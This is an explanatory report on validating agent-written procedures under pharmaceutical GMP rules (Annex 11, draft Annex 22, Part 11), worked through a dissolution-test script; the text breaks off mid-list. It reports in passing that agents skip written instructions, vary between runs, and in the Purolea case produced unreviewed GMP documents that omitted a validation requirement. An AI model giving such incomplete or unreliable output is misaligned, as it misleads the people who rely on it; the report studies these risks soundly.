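# Validating agent-written procedures once: pharmaceutical software validation applied to code that AI agents write and reuse

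## What validating once means, and what an agent-written procedure is

Computer system validation is how a drug maker shows, in documents, that a computer system does what the company uses it for and continues to do so. Pharmaceutical companies validate the software that controls filling lines, stores laboratory results and supports the release of batches. The "good practice" rules for making, testing and studying medicines, known as GxP, require this. They include good manufacturing practice (GMP). A company validates a particular version of a system for a stated use, runs it without validating it again each time, and repeats some or all of the work when there is a relevant change.

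Language models now write software that could fall under these rules. An agent is a language model that plans steps and acts through tools such as code, files and databases. When an agent writes a program for a regulated job, the company can check the result of every run, or it can validate the program as it would any other laboratory software and then use it without checking every result. Whether the second option is possible depends on what validation involves and what exactly the company would be validating.

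### Why drug makers validate software

If a program that judges tablets has a wrong limit in it, it applies that limit to every batch until somebody notices, and nobody can see the error by looking at a tablet. An analyst who misreads a number usually misreads only that one. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the part of the EU's GMP guide on computerised systems, states that replacing a manual operation with a computer should not reduce product quality, process control or quality assurance, or increase the overall risk of the process.

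The 2011 text still applies. EU inspectors and PIC/S, the international scheme through which national inspectorates align their work, published a much longer draft replacement for comment in July 2025. The introduction to Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still listed it as a work in progress in late November 2026. The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, is not yet binding, but it specifies much that the 2011 text leaves to customary practice.

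### From intended use to retirement

The industry's usual manual for risk-based validation is the *GAMP 5 Guide 2nd Edition* (2022), published by the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE). ISPE divides a system's life into concept, project, operation and retirement phases. Most of what people call "validating" happens in the project phase.

The work starts from the intended use: what the system is for, which products or records it handles, and which decision depends on its output. The company uses this to write requirements, each precise enough to test. The European Commission expects companies to base the requirements on a risk assessment and keep them traceable throughout the life cycle. The PIC/S draft is stricter. Under it, a test case does not count as validation evidence if it does not trace back to a requirement or specification. The draft also makes no exception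 for software that a company develops in-house.

The company then uses a risk assessment to decide how thoroughly to test each function. It considers how a failure would affect the patient, the product or the data, and how likely someone would be to notice it. A calculation that decides whether a batch goes to market needs much more testing than the colour of a screen, which may need only a quick look.

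Testing traditionally runs through three qualifications, whose names come from equipment:

- Installation qualification shows that the right version sits in the right environment with the right settings.
- Operational qualification shows that each function meets its specification across the range in which the company will use it, including at the limits and when something goes wrong.
- Performance qualification shows that the whole does its job in routine use.

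*Harmonizing USP <1058> and GAMP for Analytical Instrument Qualification* (Vuolo-Schuessler, Newton and colleagues, 2014) explains that the last of the three names has two meanings. In traditional computer validation it means acceptance testing by users before release, while in the United States Pharmacopeia's chapter on laboratory instruments it means continuing checks after release. According to GMP Insiders' *PIC/S Issues PI 006-4 on Qualification and Validation, Effective 1 October 2026*, the newest guidance for inspectors keeps all three names but leaves computerised systems to Annex 11.

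The US Food and Drug Administration's position is that testing is often not enough to establish that software is fit for its use, and that developers should also work in ways that prevent defects. The agency repeats this older position in *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), its guidance for makers of medical devices. Reviewing the code is one way to prevent defects.

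The company releases the system once it has reported the results and a responsible person has approved them. PIC/S would let a company go live with open points only if it documents why they cannot harm product quality, patients or data. By then the company has a file containing the requirements, risk assessment, test plan, executed tests, a matrix that links each test to its requirement, a list of deviations, and a signed report. An inspector who arrives two years later will judge the system largely by that file.

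Validation continues while the system is in use, through change control and periodic review. Under change control, somebody records each change, assesses its impact, approves it and orders new tests where needed. Periodic review is a scheduled check that the system still fits its use. When the system is retired, the company has to make sure it can still read the old records, and PIC/S would also require a final review.

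### Once per version and per use

"Validate once" holds only for one version of a system and one intended use. Both PIC/S and the FDA describe the goal as a "validated state" that the company maintains for as long as it uses the system, meaning that current evidence covers the present version, settings and use. A system can lose that state even if nobody changes it, for instance when a laboratory starts to use it on a new kind of product.

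The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), also written for device makers, reports that software failures caused 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. In 192 of those 242 (79%), a change made after the software's first production and distribution introduced the defect. The figures are old, concern only devices, and don't give a failure rate per change. Software also spends most of its life in maintenance, so one would expect many defects to date from then. Still, validation that stopped at the first release could not have caught the defects behind those 192 recalls.

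Periodic review is meant to catch what change control misses. Under the PIC/S draft, reviewers would check the changes to software, hardware, platform and interfaces since the last review, look for undocumented changes, and assess the combined effect of many small changes, both in this system and in the ones around it. They would then either confirm the validated state or send the system back for full or partial re-validation. How often they do this would depend on the risk.

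In *Transforming Computer System Validation In The Life Sciences Industry*, a July 2026 guest column in Pharmaceutical Online, Partha Anbil and Prashant Deshpande criticise the static "validate once" mindset as too slow. They estimate that validating a single large system takes 1,500 to 2,000 hours and six to twelve months, with roughly 30% of the time spent on paperwork. Their argument about pace seems right for cloud software, where a vendor may ship the next update before the customer has finished validating the last one. It applies much less to a hundred-line script in the company's own repository, which changes only when the company changes it. Even if nobody edits the script, though, the systems it runs on will change, because PIC/S expects companies to install security patches on operating systems and platforms promptly.

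### The GAMP 5 categories and custom code

How much evidence a company needs depends partly on where the software came from. GAMP 5 has four software categories, with the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 5. (Number 2 stood for firmware, and ISPE dropped it when it moved from the fourth version of the guide to the fifth.)

Category 1 is infrastructure, such as an operating system; commentators in PharmTech's *New Annex 11* also match the two. Companies qualify infrastructure and validate the applications that run on it. Vuolo-Schuessler and colleagues define the remaining categories. Category 3 covers commercial products that a company uses as supplied, such as the software of an analytical balance. Category 4 covers commercial products that a company configures to its own process, such as a chromatography data system in which the laboratory has set up its own calculations and approval steps. Category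 5 covers custom applications, including a macro or script that someone wrote for one laboratory's procedure.

Custom code gets the most scrutiny because nobody else has used it. The European Commission defines off-the-shelf software as software whose fitness "is demonstrated by a broad spectrum of users". If a popular product rounded its results wrongly, some customer would probably have noticed and complained. For a custom program, as Vuolo-Schuessler and colleagues put it, no user experience or reliability information exists, so the company has to produce all the evidence itself. A script that an agent has just written has no history of use either, and it goes into category 5.

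Wyn and Clark (2023), in *What You Need to Know About GAMP® 5 Guide, 2nd Edition*, stress that categories 3 to 5 form a continuum and that the category is only one factor. A company should scale its validation effort to the system's impact on regulated work, its complexity and its novelty, so not every short script needs the same treatment as a factory control system. A script that applies a table of limits is very simple, but its impact can be large if the release of a batch depends on its result.

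Laboratories have faced a similar problem with instruments that let analysts program their own routines, which do not fit neatly into either equipment or software. Vuolo-Schuessler and colleagues note that the pharmacopeia's chapter on instruments, at the time, did not cover how to control these routines. They propose a written procedure under which the laboratory specifies the routine, reviews the code, tests it against the specification before release, and then places it under change control. These steps apply whoever writes the code. It is harder to say whether having a model as the author matters in other ways, but the precedent suggests that the job takes a few pages and some days of work, far less than the thousands of hours needed for a company-wide system.

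### How an agent comes to keep a program

An agent given a new task has no program for it, so it reads the request, opens the files, writes code and runs it. It then uses the output or error message to revise the code until it runs and the output fits the request. Many set-ups discard the code when the session ends. The agent then starts over at the next request, even if the request is identical, and may write different code. Often only the variable names differ, but occasionally the new code handles a missing value differently.

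Storing the code avoids the repetition. The agent, or a person who supervises it, saves the program under a name, with a short description of what it does and what inputs it needs, where later sessions can search for it. When a similar request arrives, an agent finds the description, supplies the inputs and runs the stored program. The company saves the cost of a rewrite, and the same data are processed the same way each time. Some stored procedures include a call to a model, but the one in the case below is plain code.

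In this report, a *frozen procedure* is code that an agent has written and that the company stores as a fixed version, together with its dependencies, for repeated use. Saving the file is not enough, because an agent with write access can later change it, and the libraries it loads may change too. The *author model* is the model version that wrote the procedure, and the *calling agent* is the agent that later selects it and supplies its inputs. The author and caller may be the same model, but this isn't guaranteed, and a procedure may well remain in use after the model that wrote it is retired.

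### An example: judging a dissolution test

A dissolution test measures how much of a tablet's drug dissolves in a liquid in a set time. The analyst puts one tablet in each of six stirred vessels, takes a sample from each vessel at the set time, and reports the dissolved drug as a percentage of the amount on the label. The product's specification sets Q, the percentage that must dissolve by that time.

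Tablets vary, so the test has up to three stages. *Questions and Answers May 2026* (Marques and Liddell, 2026) reprints the acceptance table for immediate-release products from Chapter 711 of the United States Pharmacopeia. The numbers 5, 15 and 25 in the table are percentage points of the label amount.

| Stage | Units tested | Rule | With Q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 6 | Each unit at least Q + 5 | Each unit at least 85% |
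| S2 | 6 more, 12 in all | Average of the 12 at least Q, and no unit below Q − 15 | Average at least 80%, no unit below 65% |
| S3 | 12 more, 24 in all | Average of the 24 at least Q, no more than 2 units below Q − 15, and none below Q − 25 | Average at least 80%, no more than 2 units below 65%, none below 55% |

A batch passes as soon as it meets the rule at any stage, and testing stops there. If it misses the rule at S1 or S2, it goes on to the next stage, and if it misses at S3, it fails. The EDQM, which publishes the European Pharmacopoeia, works out the limits for the same stages at Q = 75%: 80% at S1, 60% for the lowest unit at S2, and 60% and 50% at S3. Adding five points to each gives the limits in the right-hand column above.

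Suppose the first six tablets give 91, 88, 93, 84, 90 and 89%. One is below 85%, so the batch does not pass at S1. The next six give 86, 79, 92, 88, 90 and 87%. The average of all twelve is 88.1% and no tablet is below 65%, so the batch passes at S2.

In the example used in the sections below, a laboratory asks an agent to automate this judgement. The agent writes a script that reads the instrument's result files, finds the value for each unit at the prescribed time, works out which stage the test has reached, applies the matching row of the table for the product's Q, and returns one of three verdicts: pass, test more units, or fail. The laboratory wants to keep the script and have agents call it for every batch.

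Even with a table this short, code can look right and be wrong. A script that kept applying the 85% limit to the second six tablets would send a good batch on to S3 because of the 79% result above. A script could also make the worse mistake of passing a bad batch. At S3 the limit of two low units applies to all 24 tablets, so a script that counted only the newest twelve could pass a batch with three low units.

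The table leaves some questions open. A reader asked Marques and Liddell about a test in which one unit came out at 114% while the six averaged 100%. They answered that this result meets the table, which has no upper limit and no average at S1, but that the laboratory should investigate results above 100%, since the cause may be an unsuitable filter, interference from another ingredient or poor sampling. A script that applied the table perfectly would pass the batch without flagging the result. If one of the first six units dissolves to only 50%, the batch cannot pass, because S3 allows nothing below 55%. Someone still has to decide whether the script should report this at once or only after eighteen more tablets are tested. Both points belong in the statement of intended use, before anyone writes a test.

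### Output, agent or stored procedure

A company that wants to rely on such verdicts can gather evidence about each output, the agent as a system, or the stored procedure. These options differ greatly in cost and in what the evidence proves. For example, a laboratory might judge forty dissolution tests a week, or about two thousand a year.

Checking each output means that a second analyst or a separate program works out every verdict again from the raw data. A similar check is already normal for critical data entered by hand, for which the European Commission asks for an additional check by a second operator or by validated electronic means. This provides the most direct evidence possible that a verdict is right, however the agent reached it. But each check covers only one verdict, so two thousand verdicts need two thousand checks. For a task this simple, checking takes about as much effort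 as doing the work. A laboratory with a validated program that could check every verdict could use that program to produce the verdicts instead.

Validating the agent as a system means showing that it judges dissolution tests reliably when asked, and its writing of fresh code is part of what is tested. ISPE's *GAMP Guide: Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers systems that contain a model and is meant for use alongside GAMP 5. PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* proposes rules for models in critical uses. *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2025) reports that the ISPE guide includes testing models against performance indicators and continuing to monitor them on live data.

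Evidence of that kind is statistical, and ruling out rare errors takes many test runs. If an agent errs in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance that it completes *n* independent test runs without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* = 300, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. Three hundred flawless runs are therefore still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence, with an error rate of one in a hundred, or twenty wrong verdicts a year in this laboratory. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand takes about three thousand flawless runs. Either bound holds only if future requests resemble the test requests, and it may not hold for a new model version.

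With the stored procedure, the company validates one file. A plain script returns the same verdict every time it gets the same input in the same environment, so if it passes a test today, it will also pass next year. Testers can focus on values just above and just below each limit in the table, where errors are likely. Because tests can't cover every possible input, a reviewer should also read the whole script, which can be done in an afternoon. The amount of validation work no longer grows with the number of runs, which is the main attraction of treating agent-written code the way drug makers treat other software.

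A defect that validation misses will affect every verdict until someone finds it, whereas code that an agent writes afresh each time would go wrong in different ways. But if the laboratory has recorded which version produced which verdict, it can list every affected batch once the defect is found. With fresh code, it would have to examine two thousand different programs. Being able to trace the affected batches seems worth the risk of a repeated defect, provided that the validation was thorough.

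The evidence also covers only the script, not the inputs it receives. A calling agent might give it last month's results, or enter a Q of 75% for a product whose Q is 80%. With the wrong Q, a script working exactly as validated would lower the limit at S1 from 85% to 80% and pass six tablets at 82% at the first stage.

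## Finding which rules apply to code written by a model

Two EU texts could apply to the dissolution script. Annex 11 covers computerised systems of every kind, and the proposed Annex 22 covers artificial intelligence. The choice matters because the draft of Annex 22 excludes language models from critical work. If the script counts as ordinary software, the laboratory can validate it under Annex 11 and use it to judge batches. If it counts as a use of a language model, the laboratory could not use it for batch decisions once Annex 22 took effect, however well it did in tests. The US rules do not make this distinction, but the FDA has begun to insist that people approve what agents produce.

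### The scope of draft Annex 22

The GMP inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted Annex 22 in cooperation with PIC/S. The European Commission published the draft for comment together with the new Annex 11 and a revised chapter on documentation. Annex 22 supplements Annex 11. It would apply where a system contains an AI model that a company uses in a critical application. PIC/S counts an application as critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Deciding whether a batch passes its dissolution test clearly meets that definition.

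The draft covers models that gained their function by training on data "rather than being explicitly programmed", such as a neural network that has learned from thousands of photographs to spot chipped tablets. A company could use such a network in critical work if it is static and deterministic. A static model does not keep learning in use, so its parameters stay as they were when the company tested it. A deterministic model always returns the same output for the same input. The annex does not cover models that keep learning or whose output can vary on identical input, and PIC/S adds that companies should not use them in critical applications.

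PIC/S explicitly applies the same conclusion to generative AI and large language models. The technical reason, Drapeau (2026) explains in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, is that a language model samples each next piece of text from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce two different answers. IFPMA (2026), the international federation of drug makers and their associations, also reads the draft as excluding language models outright. A company could still use one in non-critical work, provided that a person with adequate qualifications and training is always responsible for ensuring that the output suits its intended use.

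A network that keeps learning is therefore outside the annex and barred from critical work, whereas a program with no trained model in it is outside only because the annex does not concern such programs.

### A script with no model inside

PIC/S defines a model as mathematical algorithms with parameters, or weights, in an architecture that can learn patterns from training data. The dissolution script has a table of limits, some comparisons and an average. Its limits come from the pharmacopeia and the product's specification, not from training. The script is explicitly programmed in the ordinary sense, and the draft contains no condition about who or what did the programming. *Inside the EudraLex Annex 22*, a guide from the consultancy QbD Group, also places explicitly programmed systems outside the annex because they are not trained on data.

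Annex 11, however, fits the script well. The European Commission's draft of the new version applies to all types of computerised systems used in making medicines. It makes no exception for in-house software, whatever development process the company follows. The draft describes a customised system as one "individually designed to suit a specific business process", which describes the script, and it requires validation to cover customised functions as well as standard ones. The 2011 text is just as broad.

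The controls in Annex 22 would also make little sense for this script. They include test data kept separate from the training data, a record of the features that led to each classification, and a confidence score for each prediction. The script has no training data, anyone who reads the code can see why a batch failed, and there is no uncertainty to score in checking whether 79 is less than 80. The drafters evidently wrote these controls for systems whose workings people can't read directly.

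The argument against this classification depends on what counts as using a model. Under draft Annex 22, language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and a laboratory that has one write the program that judges its batches is arguably using it in such an application. The drafters do not seem to have considered this case. Drapeau observes that the word "agent" appears nowhere in the draft. EMA began the revision of Annex 11 with a concept paper, and according to GMP Publishing's summary, the main AI issue in that paper is the data and metrics for testing models. It would therefore be unwise to read the draft as permitting this use.

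Which rules apply depends largely on what counts as direct impact. A language model that evaluates the dissolution results and gives a pass or fail result has a direct impact on which tablets reach patients. A model that wrote a script, which people then reviewed, tested and approved, affects the batch only through that script. On this view, writing the script is at most a non-critical use, and a qualified person has to make sure that the output is suitable. The output is the script, and validation consists largely of checking its suitability, so a laboratory can satisfy this more cautious reading with almost no extra work by recording who reviewed the code and what qualified that person to do it.

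The drafts are best read as treating a frozen script with no model inside as custom software under Annex 11, though this is an inference because neither draft says so explicitly. A ban on language models writing any code for critical use would also cover a software vendor's programmer who accepts a few lines from a coding assistant, which no inspector could detect from the finished product. If the drafters had wanted a rule that broad, they would presumably have put it in Annex 11, which they were rewriting at the same time.

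Annex 11 also does not allow a company to ignore where the code came from. The Commission's draft bases the validation approach partly on how novel the automation is, and programs written by agents are still new to most laboratories. A company that relies on a vendor's qualification of a system remains fully responsible. It must audit or thoroughly assess the vendor, as far as the risk requires, and be able to produce and explain the documentation at its own site. A laboratory that tests the script itself does not rely on the model's developer in this way, but it would if it skipped tests because the developer had already measured how well the model writes code. An inspector may also ask why the script treats a missing value as it does, and saying that the agent wrote it that way would not answer the question.

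### When a model takes part in the run

The classification changes if the script calls a model while it runs. A *bounded model call* is a call to a model for one narrow step of a frozen procedure, with a fixed prompt, trigger and output format. Suppose analysts type remarks into the result file, such as "vessel 4 sampled two minutes late", and the laboratory wants the script to withhold its verdict when a remark casts doubt on the data. Free text is hard to handle with fixed rules, so the agent adds a step where a language model labels each remark "relevant" or "not relevant".

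This one step uses a language model in a critical application, since a wrong label could let a doubtful result through. That is true even though the rest of the script is plain code and the model can return only two labels. Annex 11 still covers the whole system, but the draft of Annex 22 excludes the model inside it.

The PIC/S exclusion of language models has no exception for deterministic ones, so an inspector could apply it as written even if a company runs a fixed copy of a model on its own servers and always takes the most likely next piece of text. The company could reasonably argue that the reasons for the exclusion don't apply to this set-up. PIC/S introduces the exclusion with the words "Following the above", directly after the passages on models that learn in use or vary in their output, and the company's model would do neither.

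Changing the design is safer. The laboratory could have analysts choose from a list of incident codes, so the script needs no model. If it needs the free text, it could train a small static classifier on old remarks and meet all the requirements of Annex 22 for it. A language model could still do a job without direct impact, such as drafting a summary of the remarks, if an analyst who has read them corrects the draft before it goes into the report.

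The same reasoning applies to the agent that calls the script and supplies the results and the value of Q. Even if the script is ordinary software, the agent is a language model working in the live process, and if it supplies the wrong Q, a bad batch can pass. The Commission's draft defines a computerised system as a function that includes operating procedures as well as hardware and software, so the company cannot treat the script as the whole system and leave the agent out. If the agent decides which Q applies, that appears to be a critical use. The company has a much better case if the agent only starts the script, and the script reads the product code from the instrument's file and looks up Q in a controlled table.

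### Where the draft stands

EMA is still revising Annex 22, so the exclusion may change. EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 public comments and, in February, expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. By June the expected date had moved to early 2027, according to the *Final Minutes* (2026) of EMA's data steering group, which also wanted the annex to agree with forthcoming general guidance on good machine learning practice. In August, Drapeau found from the inspectors' work plan that they planned to deliver a final text to the Commission in the fourth quarter of 2026, which is consistent with publication in early 2027. As of 11 August he found no final version among the EU's published GMP rules, so the July 2025 exclusion was still the published draft position.

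At EMA's February meeting, drug industry associations asked regulators to allow language models in critical GMP applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they were in "listening mode" and had no position yet. They also warned industry not to expect very detailed rules, because so many issues depend on context.

Drapeau sets out the argument for flexibility more fully. Drug makers have long validated things that vary, such as potency tests on living cells, and they entrust critical steps to people, who vary even more. They control the variation by measuring it, setting limits and monitoring it. On this argument, random output alone would be a poor reason to exclude a technology. He finds language models harder because they have other problems besides randomness: the company often can't inspect the training data, the model's apparent confidence may not match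 its correctness, and the vendor may change the model without the customer noticing. A risk-based rule would have to deal with all of these problems together, and it is not obvious how it could.

EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with one day open to experts and one closed to all but the drafting group. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry bodies as leaders of all six topics: three from EFPIA, the European drug makers' federation, two from the Parenteral Drug Association and one from ISPE. The inspectors' reasons for caution are therefore easier to find in the questions they prepared, which appear on the workshop's page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*. They asked how reliably guardrails, meaning technical limits around a model, can stop fabricated data and wrong recommendations, and how a guardrail stays validated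 when the model behind it changes. They raised the case of uses where a deficiency is hard to detect but the impact on the patient is high. They also asked whether some critical decisions are ones for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

Brendan Cuddy, chair of the inspectors' group, said in an interview with O'Connell (2026), *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafting group has to decide whether the annex can move away from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models. The annex would instead focus on a model's impact on quality and patients, and on ways to reduce the risk.

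If the annex does change, critical work might be allowed to include a bounded call to a language model, with enough controls around it. The change would matter much less for a plain, frozen script, because nearly all the concerns on EMA's list are about a model that runs in the live process, where it may invent data or change after an update, and the script contains no such model. None of the published questions is about code that a model has written, so readers may well have to infer how the final annex applies to it too.

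### Part 11 and Computer Software Assurance in the United States

Drapeau contrasts Annex 22 with the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, which proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined context of use and does not exclude any type of model in advance. For a script that contains no model, the relevant US rules are older and cover records and software in general.

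Title 21, Part 11 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs electronic records and signatures. The FDA says it generally applies to electronic records that a company creates, changes, keeps or transmits under a record requirement in another FDA regulation, which the agency calls a "predicate rule". For a tablet maker, the predicate rules are the GMP regulations in Parts 210 and 211. A dissolution verdict that supports the release of a batch is such a record, so Part 11 applies to the system that creates it. For closed systems, where the company controls access, eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* lists validation as the first control. The company has to show that the system is accurate and reliable, performs consistently as intended, and allows invalid or altered records to be recognised.

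This requirement doesn't depend on who wrote the software. A plain script can meet the demand for consistent performance fairly easily. Meeting it would be harder with an agent that writes new code for every request, because the company would have to show consistency across programs that do not yet exist.

The FDA exercises discretion in enforcing this validation clause, but drug makers may still have to validate their software because the predicate rule can also require it. The FDA states that its discretion does not extend to device makers' duty to validate production and quality system software. The GMP regulations for drugs have their own section on computers, 21 CFR 211.68.

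The FDA's guidance on computer software assurance is more recent and more practical, but the final version of 3 February 2026 covers only software that companies use in producing medical devices or in the related quality management system. The FDA's centers for devices and biologics issued it and only consulted the center for drugs. It isn't binding, even on device makers. A company that makes a combined product, such as a prefilled syringe, may come under the device rules for part of its work and could then use the guidance directly. For a tablet laboratory, it shows how the FDA thinks about software risk. The two fields may differ little in practice, since the FDA refers readers to GAMP 5, and GMP Publishing reports that EMA's concept paper planned to examine an earlier draft of the guidance for its relevance to Annex 11.

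The FDA assigns a "high process risk" to a software function if its failure could foreseeably cause a quality problem that compromises safety. Its examples include software that determines whether a product is acceptable with little or no human review. They also include a stock system that orders materials and delivers them to production, which poses an intermediate risk if a qualified person checks the materials before use and a high risk if the system also does the checking. By analogy, the dissolution script poses a high risk if its verdict goes straight to batch release, and a lower one if an analyst first compares the verdict with the raw data, though that comparison would take up much of the time the script was meant to save.

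Two further examples resemble the case of a model that writes code. In the first, a programmer uses a debugger while writing a quality system program and removes all debugger content before the program goes live. The FDA does not apply the quality system rules to the debugger. In the second, a tool generates test scripts from a user's actions on the screen, and the risk is low because errors should stay in a separate test environment. A model that writes code is like the debugger in that it is absent when the finished program runs. However, any errors it made remain in the code the company keeps. The comparison supports leaving the model itself unvalidated, but it gives no reason to test the code less.

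### The Purolea warning letter

The FDA has already acted against a drug maker over documents that AI agents had written. It inspected a manufacturer of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, in October 2025 and sent a warning letter, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April 2026. The company had used agents to create product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. The FDA held that the company's failure to review these documents for accuracy and compliance violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), part of the section on the quality unit's responsibilities. The company had also distributed drugs without validating its manufacturing process. When investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

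In *What You're Not Told by AI*, a post on ISPE's blog, Hubmayr calls this the first FDA GMP warning letter to cite inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing. Earlier letters involving AI dealt with whether the AI product was itself a medical device, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

The letter is a limited precedent for agent-written code. The investigators also found insects and filth, and the company had released products without microbiological testing, so the FDA would very probably have sent a warning letter even if the company had not used AI. The letter does not mention agent-written software, and it binds only one company. But the FDA's demand is broad enough to cover an agent-written script that judges batches. If the company resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person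 from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

With a frozen script, the quality unit can do this once for each version. If an agent wrote a new program for every test, somebody would have to review each program. The same requirement could also apply to an agent that calls the script and chooses its inputs, because its choice of Q is also an output.

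### From type of procedure to applicable rule

Except where a row states otherwise, the table covers procedures that help decide whether a batch passes. The EU column treats the July 2025 version of Annex 22 as though it were in force. In the US column, "GMP rules" means 21 CFR Parts 210 and 211, and the requirements for the quality unit are based on the Purolea letter. A device maker would instead follow the device quality system rules and could use the guidance on computer software assurance.

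| Type of procedure | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen script with no model inside | Annex 11, as custom software | GMP rules and Part 11; the quality unit clears each version of the script |
| Frozen script that calls a trained model with static parameters and deterministic output | Annex 11 for the system, plus Annex 22 for the model | GMP rules and Part 11 |
| Frozen script with a bounded call to a language model in a critical step | Annex 22 excludes the language model | GMP rules and Part 11, with no exclusion by type of model; the quality unit probably has to clear the model's output |
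| Frozen script with a bounded call to a language model in a non-critical step | Annex 11 for the system; a qualified person is responsible for the model's output | GMP rules and Part 11 where the step creates a required record |
| Frozen script with no model inside, but a calling agent decides a critical input such as Q | Annex 11 for the script; Annex 22 probably excludes the agent's part | GMP rules and Part 11; the quality unit probably has to clear the agent's choice |
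| Agent that writes new code for each run | Annex 22 excludes the agent | GMP rules and Part 11; the quality unit has to clear each new program |

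## Deciding what can be frozen

A laboratory can put almost anything an agent produces under version control, including programs, prompts and written instructions. But one-time validation works only if the stored item determines what happens in later runs. Before planning tests, the laboratory therefore has to find out how much of each run still depends on a model's output.

### Four forms, from plain code to a free agent

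*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the steps of a workflow into deterministic and probabilistic ones. A deterministic step, such as repeating an action for each item on a list, is correct only if it executes exactly as specified. A probabilistic step, such as summarising a text, calls for judgement and has no single right output. Ordinary code handles deterministic steps reliably, so a loop over eight items runs eight times. If a model manages the loop instead, it samples each decision about what to do next and may repeat or skip items.

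An agent's work can take four forms, depending on which steps the company leaves to a model.

| Form | What happens in a run | Example in the dissolution laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain code | The computer executes stored code, and no model takes part | A script reads the results and applies the table of limits |
| Code with bounded model calls | Stored code controls the sequence and calls a model for one narrow step | The same script has a model label each analyst's remark |
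| Written instructions | A model reads a stored text and works out the steps | An agent follows a page that explains the three stages |
| Free agent | A model plans the work from the request alone | An analyst asks whether a batch passed, and the agent chooses how to find out |

Plain code and code with bounded calls both count as frozen procedures, although with a bounded call a model still produces part of the result. One stored package can mix several forms. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a widely used format, the Agent Skill, which is a folder with a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference files. A script in the folder may be plain code, but an agent reads the instructions and decides whether to run it. The agent might run the dissolution script, or it might work out a verdict from the twelve numbers itself. The laboratory therefore has to classify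 the script and the instructions separately.

### Why a version number does not freeze instructions

Suppose the laboratory writes the dissolution rules on one page, approves it as version 1.0 and locks the file. An agent reads the page for every batch and works out the verdict. The agent's behaviour also depends on the model and the harness, which the version number doesn't cover. The harness is the software that supplies the model's tools, manages its input and runs its loop of actions. In the code repositories studied in *Agent Skill Evolution*, commits that revise a skill change the harness configuration more often than other commits do, which suggests that maintainers often can't change one alone.

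Results can vary even when the model stays the same. In *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had agents follow a written workflow that assigns referred patients to a care programme. They ran each of 25 cases ten times with one model. The agents got only 16% of the cases right in all ten runs, 35 points below the share they got right in a single run. Plain code would not show this drop. Scores also varied between models, with six models scoring from 28% to 60% on the same text.

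Agents also skip instructions. In *SIGIL*, Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026) tested 11 sets of instructions, such as rules on handling health data, where getting the task right includes following the prescribed steps. Agents that worked directly from the text met between 26.2% and 54.0% of the requirements on average, depending on the model. Qi and colleagues explain that an improvement an agent saves as code runs as written, but if the agent saves it as text, a model decides at each run whether to follow it.

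A company could also lock the harness and run a fixed copy of the model without random sampling. That would remove much of the variation, though perhaps not all. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found only 95% reproducibility for a commercial model with its randomness setting at zero. A company that controls its own hardware can probably achieve higher reproducibility.

But repeatability alone would not be enough. A reviewer who reads in the script that each of the first six units must reach Q + 5 knows how the script will treat results of 84% and 85% in every future batch. Nobody can work out from a model's parameters how it will judge the next batch, even if it has judged two hundred correctly and always answers the same question in the same way. Instructions that a model interprets therefore need the same kind of statistical testing as a whole agent.

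### Three conditions for freezing

*A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) proposes turning an agent's procedure into code once three conditions hold: the set of tools is stable, the output has a fixed structure, and developers can list every branch the procedure can take. Freezing the procedure this way means a model doesn't have to work it out afresh each time. Developers can later "thaw" it and return it to training.

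The reasons are practical. If each request needs a different database, a programmer can't write a fixed database call. If the output isn't structured, a test program can't compare it with the expected result. And the code won't handle a branch that nobody foresaw.

The condition on branches should be read more strictly than it is worded. A procedure is ready to freeze only if the company can list its branches and write down the test that selects each one. "Go on to S2 if any unit is below Q + 5" is such a test, but "Withhold the verdict if a remark casts doubt on the data" is not. In one workflow that Xu and colleagues tested, staff must compare a business's name with its website, address and email, and use their experience to tell typing errors from invented details. Anyone can list the two outcomes, but the workflow gives no criteria for choosing between them. Compiled versions of it got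 only 62% to 64% of cases right.

*Compile Away Uncertainty* (2026) decides separately for each operation whether to freeze it. Explicit, repeatable operations become programs, and a model still handles those that depend on meaning, context or changing observations. This seems right for laboratory work, where a procedure may be mostly mechanical steps with one or two that need judgement.

The evidence for the freezing rule is thin, because Liu and colleagues report no experiment on it. They also state that they have not tested their central hypothesis, a separate claim that a company can add procedures without changing how the system responds to extra computing capacity, and add capacity without changing what the procedures do. The checks they did run concern a small program that refuses unauthorised or outdated data. The rule is still sensible engineering advice, but a laboratory that uses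 it should give its own reasons in the validation file.

### When frozen code gives the same result twice

Frozen code is not automatically deterministic. Liu and colleagues require fixed inputs, fixed versions of dependencies and external services, a fixed random seed and a fixed execution environment. A script with no model in it can violate any of these conditions:

- **Inputs.** A script that opens the newest file in the results folder can receive the same command on Monday and Tuesday and return different verdicts. It should take the name of a particular file.
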